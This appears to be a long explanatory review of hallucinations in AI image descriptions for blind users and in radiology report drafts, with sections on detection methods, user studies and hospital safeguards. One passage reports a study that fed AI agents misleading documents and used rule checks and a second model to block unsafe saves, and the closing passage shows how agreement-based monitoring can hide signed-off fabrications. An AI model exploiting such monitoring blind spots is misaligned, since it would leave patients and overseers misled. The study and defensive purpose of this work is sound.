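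The team then ran an online experiment in which 100 blind and visually impaired people read captions with different wording. People were more likely to blame a mismatch on the caption when it stressed the chance of being wrong than when it stressed the chance of being right. For example, "there's a 20% chance I could be wrong" and "I'm 80% sure" give the same probability, but the first draws attention to the possibility of error.

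This method is harder to apply to current apps. The Microsoft software produced one short sentence with one confidence score. A modern description may contain 20 claims, some reliable and some not. Chen and colleagues also point out that commercial models often don't provide a score.

Hedges can also mislead when they don't match the errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one participant judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no words such as "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

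Users disagree about whether they want warnings that a description may be wrong. An app told one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants that her cat was a rattlesnake, and she would have liked to know if the app was only 10% sure. Another would use an accuracy score to decide when to find a person to read a document. A third doubted that any score could be meaningful, because the app has nothing to compare its reading with. A fourth was too busy to listen to explanations.

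### Showing people where descriptions differ

Chen and colleagues built a tool that saves users from comparing several apps themselves. It sends a photograph and a question to three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) three times each, producing nine descriptions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits these into individual facts and groups those about the same thing.

The user can read the result in two forms. A merged description includes the alternatives where the descriptions differ, such as a coffee table with a "marble or glass or wood" top, and can show how many of the nine descriptions contain each one. A shorter summary lists what the models' descriptions have in common, where they conflict, and which details came from only one model. For a photograph of a living room, the summary included a warning that Claude had described the main piece of furniture as a bed,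 while Gemini had described it as an armchair or couch.

#### The experiment

Fifteen blind people tested the tool, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception. All had used AI description apps before. The researchers chose nine difficult images. Three involved tasks that models do badly, such as reading maps and charts, three were poor photographs, and three called for an opinion, for example on how a room looked.

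Each participant saw three images with a single description, three with a plain list of all nine descriptions, and three with the merged description and summary. The researchers varied which images went with which format. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, which could mean a false claim, a claim the image could not support, or an opinion. They then rated how reliable the information seemed, from 1 to 7.

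| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged description and summary as with a single description. Their flags were also more accurate. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 13% of the claims they flagged in the merged format were sound, compared with 22% in single descriptions.

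The 4.9 figure overstates how much better people became at finding errors. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more errors to find, but the study doesn't report what share of the errors participants caught. A fairer test would be to plant a known number of errors in one description and count how many of them people find with and without the comparison.

The fall in perceived reliability was appropriate in this experiment because the researchers had picked images that models find difficult. With an easy image, such as a sharp photograph of a cereal box, the same fall might lead people to doubt a correct answer. The experiment included no easy images to test this.

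When participants had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on disagreement between the descriptions, which was their reason for flagging 97 of 101 claims in the list format and 112 of 118 in the merged format. This also led to false alarms. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. With a single description, the most common reason for suspicion was a lack of detail, which can point to an omission but is little help in judging whether the details given are true.

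#### What participants preferred

Eleven of the 15 participants ranked the summary first, and 14 preferred some form of comparison over a single description. Thirteen found the plain list too much to take in, because a screen reader goes through text in order and the listener has to remember each version. Some also found the merged description overwhelming.

All 15 participants said they would use the tool again, mostly for important matters. One wanted to use it to check the path of a tornado. Others liked it for questions of taste. A man who posts pictures of his guide dog was pleased that one model had described a photograph of a dragonfly as out of focus. He would have missed this if he had asked only ChatGPT.

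Preferences might change in daily use. Participants were paid to look for errors and had four minutes for each image, while someone standing in a shop may want only a one-word answer.

### When the models agree

One participant in Chen and colleagues' study felt "pretty secure" about anything the models agreed on, because she took agreement as a sign of high confidence. That inference is safe only if the models make their errors independently.

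Suppose three models each answer a question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases ($0.8^3$) and all three are wrong in 0.8% ($0.2^3$). Even if they always choose the same wrong answer when all three are wrong, an answer they all agree on is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that 15% of photographs mislead all three models into the same wrong answer, and that the models make occasional independent errors on the rest. Each model can still be right 80% of the time overall. All three are right together in about 71% of cases and wrong together in about 15%, so an answer they agree on is right about 83% of the time, barely better than the 80% for one model alone.

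These numbers are invented, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often all their models shared an error. But there are good reasons to expect shared errors. The models learn from similar text and images, so they probably have similar language priors, and in a comparison they all receive the same photograph. In the captioning study described earlier, three of the four models named Pepsi when shown a carton of Sprite Zero with the brand name out of view.

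Two apps may use the same model. At the time of Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o powered both ChatGPT and Be My AI, so a user who checked one against the other might have been asking the same model twice. Repeating the question in one app can also produce the same error again. In Adnin and Das's picture of the man with the dog, Be My AI consistently put the cane and the leash in the wrong hands.

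Disagreement between models is stronger evidence than agreement. If one model reads "6 mg" and another "8 mg", at least one must be wrong, regardless of their training data. The user then knows to find another kind of source, such as a pharmacist or a barcode. Software can compare the readings without involving the user, but it will also miss errors that the models share.

### Do blind users trust AI too much?

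People over-trust a description if they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. The best evidence that blind users do this is Hong and Kacorri's experiment, where participants were almost as certain about the errors they accepted as about the correct labels. The captions study also suggests this, though it had only six participants.

Like the woman who said she trusted captions only 50%, participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment were more sceptical of AI image descriptions in general than of the particular ones they read. Before the experiment, they rated the reliability of AI image descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They then rated the individual descriptions at 5.78, although the researchers had chosen difficult images.

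Blind users who blame themselves for a wrong description may be less likely to suspect the model. When Be My AI's descriptions were wrong, all 19 of Adnin and Das's participants first suspected the photograph, for example its lighting or angle, or an object that was hard to make out. One participant thought that the picture with the swapped cane and leash might have been turned around during the upload, but the researchers had supplied the picture and it had not been turned around. Sakib and colleagues call this tendency a "self-blame bias".

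Blaming the photograph is often reasonable, since flaws such as blur or poor framing lead to many more errors. But a blind user usually can't tell a bad photograph from a bad answer. Someone who always suspects the photograph will keep retaking it and may never learn which mistakes the model makes on good ones. Apps could help by reporting specific problems, such as a label that runs out of the frame. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' participants found Be My AI's advice too general because the app suggested things like holding the camera steady when the problem was that the object was cut off.

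The evidence against over-trust is mostly self-reported. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants double-checks medicines but doesn't care whether a can holds Coke or Pepsi. Under the rule above, ignoring a possible mistake about a soft drink is sensible and not a sign of over-trust. Dey and colleagues' participants preferred to ask a person about financial, medical and navigation questions. The two papers come from the same research group and describe very similar interviews, so some participants may appear in both.

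People also seem to have used Be My AI fairly cautiously. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, 88% of the everyday uses took place in familiar surroundings and 73% involved familiar items, where errors are easier to notice. This could reflect caution, or that people spend most of their time at home. Some participants also refused to use the app for walking in the street.

But the caution users describe doesn't always extend to medicines. Nearly half of the people in the survey described earlier said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. The interview studies recruited mainly through blindness organisations, mailing lists and personal contacts, so their participants may know more about the technology's faults than most users do.

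Blind users seem to choose sensibly when to be careful, but they often fail to recognise wrong descriptions. Radiologists also accept false suggestions from AI, even though they can see the image, so these mistakes don't make blind users unusually gullible.

### What people would use instead

Whether someone relies on AI too much also depends on what they could do without it. Many pictures on social media have no description, so a person who refuses automatic captions may learn nothing about them. Someone choosing between two cans that feel identical would guess right half the time. If Hong and Kacorri's recogniser kept its 76% accuracy on those cans, it would be a clear improvement for someone choosing a drink, but still far too unreliable for someone with an allergy.

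Sighted helpers aren't always available, and they don't always describe things well. One of Adnin and Das's participants had come to prefer Be My AI's descriptions because, in the participant's view, some people have no idea what a blind person wants to know. Dey and colleagues' participants valued asking family and friends for help less often and keeping some personal matters to themselves. They knew that the company behind the app might keep their photographs. One said that "convenience kind of wins" and now photographed cards more often, despite having been wary of doing so.

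Dey and colleagues argue that a relative who misreads a label can express doubt, look again and be held responsible, while an app may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Their participants reserved human help for important matters, but this works only if they can tell in advance what will be important. A routine work form may not seem worth a phone call, yet the person whose app changed January 10th to October 1st could have missed a deadline by almost nine months.

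## Can software catch false claims before anyone reads them?

Software can catch some false claims, but the methods tested so far miss many and discard some true statements. Researchers have worked mostly on radiology, using four approaches. Some need access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, while others need only its answers.

| Approach | What it needs | What it produces | Main weakness |
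|---|---|---|---|
| Change how the model picks words | The model's word probabilities or its weights | A different report | Can cause omissions |
| Ask the same model several times | Only the model's answers | A warning, or no answer | Passes errors that the model repeats |
| Read the model's internal activity | The model's weights and many labelled examples | A risk score for each claim | Needs a new detector for each model |
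| Check each claim against the image | The image and a second tool | A risk score or a correction | The second tool makes mistakes too |

### Changing how the model picks words

**Contrastive decoding** tries to weaken the language prior (what the model would expect to say from the text alone) while the model is writing. For each word, the software runs the model twice, once with the image $I$ and once with a blurred, masked or blank copy $I'$. It then scores each candidate word $w$ as

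$$\text{score}(w)=(1+\alpha)\log P(w\mid I,c)-\alpha\log P(w\mid I',c),$$

where $c$ is the text so far and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Words that the image makes more likely gain, and words that it makes less likely lose.

In the earlier jam jar example, the poor photograph favoured "raspberry" by 3 to 1, but the language prior still left "strawberry" ahead by 3 to 1. With $\alpha=1$, contrastive decoding in effect counts the photograph's evidence twice, which makes the odds even. Any larger $\alpha$ gives the right answer, "raspberry". But the method also amplifies misleading evidence, such as a reflection that makes one word look like another.

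With this formula, a nonsense word whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand would score higher than both flavours. Developers therefore usually limit the method to words to which the model already gives a fairly high probability, for example those at least half as likely as its top choice. This restriction can also block the correction. Here it would exclude "raspberry", because 25% is less than half of 75%.

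Two studies of general-purpose models cast doubt on whether the subtraction helps. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the method's improvements on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects in photographs, highly misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that in free-form text the improvement came entirely from the restriction to likely words, which makes the output less random. A fair test should therefore compare contrastive decoding with a model that always writes its most probable next word.

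#### CWCD

The University at Buffalo method described earlier is called category-wise contrastive decoding (CWCD). It starts afresh under each of eight headings, such as the heart, the pleura and the bones, so a finding in one section can't influence a finding in the next (Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues, *CWCD*, 2026). The copy $I'$ is the X-ray with the relevant area masked.

The team tested the parts separately on 912 X-rays. Both scores below measure agreement with the radiologist's report on a scale from 0 to 100. The second also covers details such as location.

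| Version | Findings | Findings and details |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (LLaVA-Rad) | 62.1 | 24.1 |
| With contrastive decoding only | 60.0 | 24.7 |
| With separate headings only | 62.6 | 27.3 |
| With both (CWCD) | 62.5 | 28.0 |

Most of the gain came from the separate headings. With both changes, 68.6% of the findings the model reported were right, up from 65.5%, but it detected only 61.1% of the real findings (its sensitivity), down from 63.4%.

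The masks in this test covered areas that radiologists had marked or looked at while reporting, and a hospital has no such record for a new X-ray. On a second collection, where software placed the masks, the share of named findings that were correct rose from 81.9% to 89.2%, while sensitivity fell only from 83.8% to 82.6%. That result is more encouraging, but the team did not test which part of the method produced the improvement on this collection.

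#### CCD and LEAD

*CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes clinical contrastive decoding, which uses a separate image classifier to estimate the probability of each of 14 findings. The software adds a list of the findings rated above 50% to the prompt, then averages the model's word scores with and without that list, rather than subtracting the language prior as the method's name suggests. It also adjusts the score of each finding's name to reflect the classifier's estimate. With the default settings, an estimate of 20% for pleural effusion roughly halves the odds that the model will write those words. No estimate can change the odds by more than a factor of about three.

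On one large collection of chest X-rays, CCD raised the MAIRA-2 model's score for findings and details from 16.2 to 19.0, a gain of 17%. Ordinary contrastive decoding lowered it to 15.9. The gain from CCD was 28% on a second collection and 4% on a third.

Most of the improvement on this measure came from the list in the prompt, a step the team designed to reduce omissions. That step gave a score of 18.8 by itself, while the step meant to suppress false findings gave only 16.7. The 17% gain is therefore weak evidence that CCD prevents fabrications. A wrong entry in the list could also cause a fabrication, much as misleading notes caused model errors in the MC-CXR experiment.

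*LEAD* (layer-wise expert-aligned decoding; Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the model. The team trained 14 small classifiers on the image encoder's output and fed their features into every layer of the language model, where a learned gate controls how much of this information gets through. They retrained Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, in three sizes with and without the addition.

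| Model size (parameters) | F1 score without LEAD | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| 4 billion | 0.248 | 0.260 |
| 8 billion | 0.274 | 0.346 |

Writing the classifier's results into the largest model's prompt gave 0.291, so the deeper connection helped. The smaller models gained much less, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to run such a system on a phone. The F1 scores also don't measure how many false findings disappeared.

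### Asking the same model several times

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random its choice of words is. At a higher temperature, repeated answers to the same question differ more, and software can treat the claims that keep changing as doubtful. The vote among six models that Wang and Li tested uses the same idea across models. (Their other warning sign, a long output, needs no repetition but mostly separated one type of question from another.)

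#### RadFlag

*RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) applied this to whole chest X-ray reports. The report model writes one report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 then counts how many of the ten at least partly support each sentence of the first report. RadFlag flags a sentence if the count falls below a cut-off. The team chose the cut-off using 300 reports, aiming to flag no more than about 5% of the true sentences.

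For MedVersa, the model that invented a pneumothorax in the Seoul study, the cut-off was six. These are the results for another 208 of its reports:

| | True sentences | False sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 147 |
| Not flagged | 852 | 375 |

Nearly three quarters of the sentences RadFlag flagged were false, but it caught only 28% of all the false ones. Deleting the flagged sentences lowered the share of false sentences from 37% to 31% but barely changed the reports' quality scores.

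RadFlag caught 7 of the 11 false sentences about bones and joints, and 54 of 141 about tubes and other devices. It caught only 9 of 72 about the pleura, the category that includes pneumothorax, and wrongly flagged 7 true ones. This is a serious gap because a doctor might act on an invented pneumothorax within minutes. (These figures correct for two swapped columns in the paper's breakdown by category, an error its totals reveal.)

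The evaluation also used GPT-4 to label which sentences were true, by comparing them with the radiologist's report. Its labels agreed with clinicians' on 84% of a sample. Using GPT-4 as both filter and judge may have made RadFlag look better than it is, because if GPT-4 misreads a sentence the same way in both roles, the error counts as a success.

The flags may be more useful for screening whole reports. The 57 reports with at least two flagged sentences averaged 4.2 false sentences, compared with 1.9 in the other 151. A hospital could withhold drafts with two or more flags and have radiologists write those reports from scratch, but the remaining drafts would still average nearly two false sentences each.

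#### Semantic entropy

For short answers, software can measure disagreement with a single number. It puts answers with the same meaning into one group, so that "collapsed lung" and "pneumothorax" count as the same answer. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the **discrete semantic entropy** is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_{10}p_i.$$

Suppose that a model answers a question about an X-ray ten times. Six answers mean pneumothorax, three mean pleural effusion and one means that the X-ray is normal. Then

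$$H=-(0.6\log_{10}0.6+0.3\log_{10}0.3+0.1\log_{10}0.1)=0.133+0.157+0.100=0.39.$$

The score is 0 if all ten answers agree and 1 if all ten differ. The software answers the question only if the score is no higher than a chosen cut-off.

| How ten answers divide | Entropy | Cut-off of 0.3 | Cut-off of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | Answered | Answered |
| 6 and 4 | 0.29 | Answered | Answered |
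| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.39 | Withheld | Answered |
| All different | 1 | Withheld | Withheld |

The second row shows that even the stricter cut-off lets through almost any disagreement when there are only two competing answers, because the entropy can then never exceed 0.301. A model that answered "left" six times and "right" four times would pass.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, applied both cut-offs to 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times and grouped their own answers. At the stricter cut-off, accuracy on the questions still answered rose from 51.7% to 76.3% for GPT-4o and, according to the paper, from 54.8% to 63.8% for GPT-4.1. The 63.8% appears to be a misprint for 68.3%, which matches both the paper's stated gain of 13.5 percentage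 points and its separate results for the two sets of questions.

The table converts the percentages into numbers of questions, using 68.3% for GPT-4.1.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the filter | 365 | 387 |
| Right answers with it | 255 | 341 |
| Wrong answers without the filter | 341 | 319 |
| Wrong answers with it | 79 | 158 |
| Questions left unanswered | 372 (52.7%) | 207 (29.3%) |

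For GPT-4o, the filter removed about 262 wrong answers but also 110 right ones. That could be worthwhile where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

But the semantic entropy filter mostly kept easy questions. Of the 334 that GPT-4o still answered, 294 were about the type of scan, the plane or the organ shown, which a radiologist can tell at a glance. The filter did little for questions about what was abnormal, which matter most in a report. Of the 125 such questions in one set, GPT-4o answered only 11 and got four right. GPT-4.1 answered 31 and got three right, a lower share than without the filter.

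Grouping 15 answers takes 210 comparisons, because the software checks every pair in both directions. The team estimated that each question would take about six seconds and cost about $0.72 with GPT-4o if the comparisons ran at the same time. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) proposes a score for short answers that needs three runs of the model instead of 20 or more.

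### Reading the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may show that a claim is doubtful even when the claim's wording does not. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar, 2024) describes a detector that uses this activity in MedVersa. It takes 4,096 numbers for each token from one of the model's middle layers. A small neural network combines the numbers for all the tokens in a finding into a single risk score between 0 and 1.

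The team trained the detector on 1,923 examinations and tested it on 424 from other patients. Its AUROC was 0.8751, which means it would give a randomly chosen false finding a higher risk than a randomly chosen true one about 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. RadFlag scored 0.7999 on the same reports. A simpler score based on the model's uncertainty about each word scored only 0.7361, partly because a model may assign similar probabilities to two wordings of the same true finding.

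The share of warnings that would be correct in use also depends on how common false findings are, which an AUROC doesn't reflect. A detector with this score might catch 80% of false findings and wrongly flag 20% of true ones. If 100 of every 1,000 findings were false, it would flag 80 false findings and 180 true ones, and radiologists might soon start to ignore its warnings.

ReXTrust did slightly better on findings that could affect a patient's treatment, with an AUROC of 0.8963. But it was much less reliable for some findings than for others. On the findings it was most confident about, its F1 score was 0.91 for those mentioning pneumonia, 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes.

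The detector does not take the X-ray as input. It was trained on labels that GPT-4o made by comparing MedVersa's findings with radiologists' reports, so it may flag a real abnormality as false if the radiologist missed it. It also reads the activity of only one model, so a hospital that switched to a different report model would need a new detector. A hospital that bought access to a commercial model would usually have to rely on the vendor to build one.

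### Checking each claim against the image

A model can confidently repeat a false claim, and only a check against the image can show that it is false. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) proposes a separate model that checks the phrases of a report against the X-ray. The paper explains that a medical reference work can describe what a pneumothorax looks like but can't show whether a particular patient has one. A general language model used as a judge may not compare its conclusions with the patient's image, and it can also hallucinate.

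#### Measurements

A measuring program can check numerical claims. *FactCheXcker* (2024) describes software that uses separate measurement tools to correct the numbers in a finished report, without retraining the model that wrote it. The paper reports far fewer false measurements and no loss of readability.

A measuring tool can catch wrong distances that RadFlag might miss. In one RadFlag example, a model correctly placed the tip of a breathing tube 2.5 inches from the point where the windpipe divides, but wrote 3.5 inches in another sample. RadFlag counts such a sample as partial support, so it can let a wrong distance pass. But a measuring tool can't check claims that contain no measurement, and it can measure the wrong structure.

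#### Marked regions

Some models, including MAIRA-2, mark the part of the image that each finding refers to. This shows a radiologist where to look, but it doesn't prove that the finding is real. A model that wrongly reports a left pneumothorax can still draw a box in a plausible place, around the edge of the left lung.

A method called CLEAR, presented in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tests whether the marked region matters. It checks one phrase at a time:

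1. MAIRA-2 marks the region that the phrase seems to describe.
2. The software blurs that region.
3. The original model writes a new report from the blurred image.
4. The software checks whether the phrase survives, and how much less well it now matches the image.
5. A small estimator combines these signs into a risk score.

In one of the paper's examples, the X-ray showed a small amount of fluid around the right lung (a pleural effusion). CLEAR gave a risk of 0.76 to the false sentence "There are no signs of pleural effusion or pneumothorax" and 0.26 to a true one about the ribs and collarbones.

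The paper compares CLEAR with the sampling methods on reports by four models. Each figure is the AUROC as a percentage, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Model that wrote the report | RadFlag | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with altered images | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 70.0% | 73.4% | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | 70.3% | 72.9% | 74.3% | 79.1% |
| Lingshu | 61.2% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 75.0% |
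| Qwen | 58.6% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 68.4% |

CLEAR did best with all four. RadFlag did worse here than in the ReXTrust study, and its score depended heavily on which model wrote the report. A hospital therefore can't assume that a detector will work as well on the hospital's model as it did in a paper.

Two language models labeled the phrases for this comparison, and the team dropped any phrase on which the models disagreed, which probably made the test easier. A smaller test used 100 true phrases and 100 false copies, made by changing a detail such as left to right. Clinicians reviewed all 200. On the phrases from reports, CLEAR scored 80.1% and RadFlag 76.7%.

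Statements that something is normal or absent made up 80% of CLEAR's false alarms and 87% of its misses. The statement "no pneumothorax" stays in the report when the edge of the lung is blurred, whether or not a pneumothorax is present. RadFlag has a related weakness, because it treats a normal finding as supported unless another sample contradicts it. Both methods may therefore be weakest at catching false statements that nothing is wrong.

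### What to do with a doubtful sentence

Deleting doubtful sentences to remove fabrications can also remove true findings. If RadFlag had deleted every sentence it flagged, MedVersa's 208 reports would have lost 54 true statements, and readers would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

Marking the sentence keeps the information but adds work. It may also make the unmarked sentences look safer than they are; with RadFlag, 31% of them were false. In the eye-tracking study of mammography described earlier, experienced readers found fewer cancers when the software had left them unmarked, and radiologists might likewise miss errors in unmarked sentences. Wienholt and colleagues also suggest that people may rely too much on answers that pass a filter.

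Withholding the whole answer is the safest choice for a single question if the user can get help elsewhere. A stricter cut-off removes more false claims but also more true ones, and a claim that the model repeats in all 15 answers passes at any cut-off. GPT-4o, for instance, confidently but wrongly described one image as an MRI scan without contrast dye, and the filter missed the error because there was no disagreement to detect.

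The evidence on the newest models comes from text alone. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on invented patient records. The agents were asked to write summaries and update follow-up plans, and many cases included a document with a misleading statement. Before an agent could save anything, fixed rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. A second language model then compared the entry with the records.

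Without these checks, 19.4% of attempts contained a serious error, compared with 16.7% with the rules alone, a difference that could be due to chance. With both checks, the rate fell to 13.2%. Between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions would have caused no error. The agents could revise and try again, and the number of tasks they completed correctly did not drop noticeably. Such retries might frustrate a person waiting for a description.

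Similar rules could catch some false claims in draft reports without analyzing the images. For example, if the hospital sent the model no earlier scan, software could flag every sentence that calls a finding "unchanged" or "new".

The tests in this section used stored images or simulated cases. None measured whether the software led radiologists to sign fewer false statements or blind users to act on fewer. Most also used models that developers have since replaced, and newer models may make errors that are harder to detect.

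### What could run in a phone app

The simplest safeguard for a description app is to check the photograph before the model runs. Ordinary software on the phone can check that a photograph exists, that the file opens and that the picture isn't completely black or blank. If any check fails, the app should report the problem and not send the question. This would prevent the model from describing a picture it never received because an upload failed.

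The phone can also estimate brightness and sharpness, and prompt the user to retake a photograph that is too dark or blurred to read. These checks can't easily detect a sharp photograph of the wrong side of the packet. That takes a model, and models trained to reject such photographs sometimes reject good ones too.

| Method | Could a description app use it? |
|---|---|
| Checking for a missing or unreadable file | Yes, on the phone itself |
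| Repeated sampling | Yes, with any model, at the cost of time and money |
| Contrastive decoding | Only with access to the model's word probabilities, and at about twice the computing cost |
| Reading internal activity | Only if the app maker runs the model or its developer provides the detector |
| Checking against the image | For some tasks, such as comparing a label with a separate text reader or barcode scanner |

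Repeated sampling is the easiest of the model-based methods to add, because it needs only the model's answers. Sampling fifteen answers costs $0.72 per question, which would be expensive for someone who uses the app all day. Most of that is for comparing the answers in pairs, so five answers would cost about $0.10 at the same prices, though they would give a rougher measure of doubt. A six-second wait may be acceptable for a letter but is too long for live video. The tool by Chen and colleagues described earlier also collects several descriptions, but it shows users the differences and lets them decide.

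Wienholt and colleagues tested their filter only on medical images, so its accuracy on blind people's photographs is unknown. Developers would also need to choose the cut-off carefully. If a model read a medicine label as "6 mg" nine times and "8 mg" six times, the entropy would be 0.29, and the answer would pass even the stricter of the study's two cut-offs. An app could instead withhold a dose whenever any two readings differ, although this would not catch a number that the model misread the same way every time.

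## What do hospitals, app makers and regulators do, and does it work?

Hospitals and app makers rely mostly on people to catch false claims. A radiologist reviews and signs each draft report, and a description app warns its users to have important answers checked. Hospitals also use several other safeguards, but direct evidence supports few of them.

| Safeguard in radiology | Purpose | Evidence with draft reports |
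|---|---|---|
| Review and signature | Keep false statements out of the patient's record | No loss of accuracy in one blinded review, which was too small to rule out a modest effect |
| Reading the image before the draft | Stop the draft from steering the radiologist | None; little benefit in one mammography experiment |
| Testing on local patients | Avoid launching a model that works badly at that hospital | Indirect: the same model performs differently on different X-rays |
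| Limits on types of examination | Keep the model away from images unlike its training data | None |
| Monitoring after launch | Notice errors that appear or increase later | Descriptions of methods, but no measured effect on false findings |

### Review and signature

In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for radiologists in the United States, adopted the Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence. These recommendations, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, reserve AI output for a "qualified end-user", meaning a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without AI and judge whether the AI's output is valid. They also advise against sharing or permanently storing the output until that person has incorporated it into the usual report.

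The closest figures on how many AI errors radiologists catch in review come from studies of lung nodules on chest X-rays. Alshahrani and Behzad report false-positive rates of 5.8% to 27.6% for AI alone and 2.4% to 12.6% after radiologists checked its output. On those figures, review removed a little over half of the false positives. The studies covered only one kind of finding, and a nodule is quicker to check than a page of text.

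*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a newer evaluation of Aidoc's First Read on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, in which radiologists who used the AI drafts made significantly fewer major errors. But this result doesn't show that fabrications also fell.

The FDA has doubted that radiologists can be the main check on AI. In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the agency to let some companies sell new detection, diagnosis and triage software without a review of each product. The company argued that radiologists readily notice unsafe changes in such software when they look at the images, or through routine testing. The FDA rejected this argument in April 2026, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency wrote that nobody may know a patient's true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a wrong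 one. For example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether an alarm on a screening mammogram is false.

Drafts written by software raise the same problem, though the FDA's letter was not about them. A radiologist checking a draft can see that a patient has no breathing tube, but can't always tell from one X-ray whether a faint shadow is fluid.

### Reading the image first

A radiologist who reads the AI's draft report first may look mainly for what it mentions. Interpreting the image first should prevent this. AI can read an image before the radiologist, at the same time or afterwards, and the order may affect comparisons of its performance, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies.

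No trial appears to have compared these orders using draft reports. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, deciding first made little difference.

The order is also hard to enforce. Northwestern's radiologists attest that they interpreted the images independently, but the attestation doesn't show whether they looked at the images or the draft first. Reading the images first would use up some of the time that drafts save, though probably not all of it, because the radiologist would still have less to dictate.

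### Local testing and limits on use

A model that does well in a published study can do badly at a particular hospital, where the scanners, patients and reporting habits may be different. The American College of Radiology (ACR) therefore recommends that local experts agree on what performance is acceptable, then test each model on the practice's own data. They can run the test on a system with no connection to patient care, or let a few radiologists use the model first.

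Earlier results support the reasoning behind local tests. The eight models Ruffini and colleagues tested took shortcuts to different degrees in two collections of X-rays. AIRead's reports of fluid around the lung would be right much less often in a clinic where few patients have it than they were in Seoul. But no study appears to have compared hospitals that tested a model locally with those that did not.

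A local test can reveal common errors but will usually miss rare ones. If a hospital checks $n$ drafts and finds no invented pneumothorax, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 drafts. Northwestern's 22 unconfirmed pneumothorax alerts, for example, amount to about one in 4,400 drafts. At that rate, a sample of 300 drafts would have a 93% chance of containing none.

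In comments to the FDA, ACR (2026) noted that US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large institutions may be able to cover these costs themselves, but small practices may have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

Hospitals can also restrict a model to certain examinations. ACR recommends that they document which images each model may receive, for example whether it accepts scans of children. Ordinary software can usually enforce such a limit, because the scan's file normally records the patient's age and the type of examination. This should stop a model trained on adults' chest X-rays from reporting on a child's, but it can't prevent fabrications on the permitted images.

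### Monitoring and Mosaic's method

A model's error rate can change after launch, for example when a hospital buys new scanners or the vendor updates the software. Mosaic's Nina Kottler, who is also a co-author of the multi-society statement, described a framework with four phases in the interview with Hall:

1. Validate the model's accuracy on a large number of cases and identify its strengths and weaknesses.
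2. Study how radiologists use it in clinical care.
3. Monitor it continuously.
4. Intervene when necessary, then reassess.

Kottler stressed that this should evaluate how people work with the AI as well as the AI itself. In Mosaic's monitoring method, which is still under development, a language model extracts the findings from radiologists' reports and compares them with the AI's output. This sorts the cases into agreements and disagreements but doesn't show whether the report or the AI was correct. Radiologists then review a sample of both kinds, and the company extrapolates the results to the rest.

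The automated comparison of the AI's output with the signed report can catch an invented finding, such as a pneumothorax, only if the radiologist deleted it. If the radiologist signed the report without removing it, the two agree, so the error appears to be a correct finding.

Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 reports, of which 1,000 contain a fabrication and another 1,000 need some other correction, which the radiologists always make. The table shows what happens if radiologists catch 80% or 50% of the fabrications.

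| | 80% caught | 50% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications deleted (report and AI disagree) | 800 | 500 |
| Fabrications signed (report and AI agree) | 200 | 500 |
| Other corrections (report and AI disagree) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overall agreement | 82% | 85% |

In this example, agreement rises when radiologists become less careful. A manager who looked only at agreement might conclude that the model had improved, even though the number of fabrications that radiologists signed off on had more than doubled.

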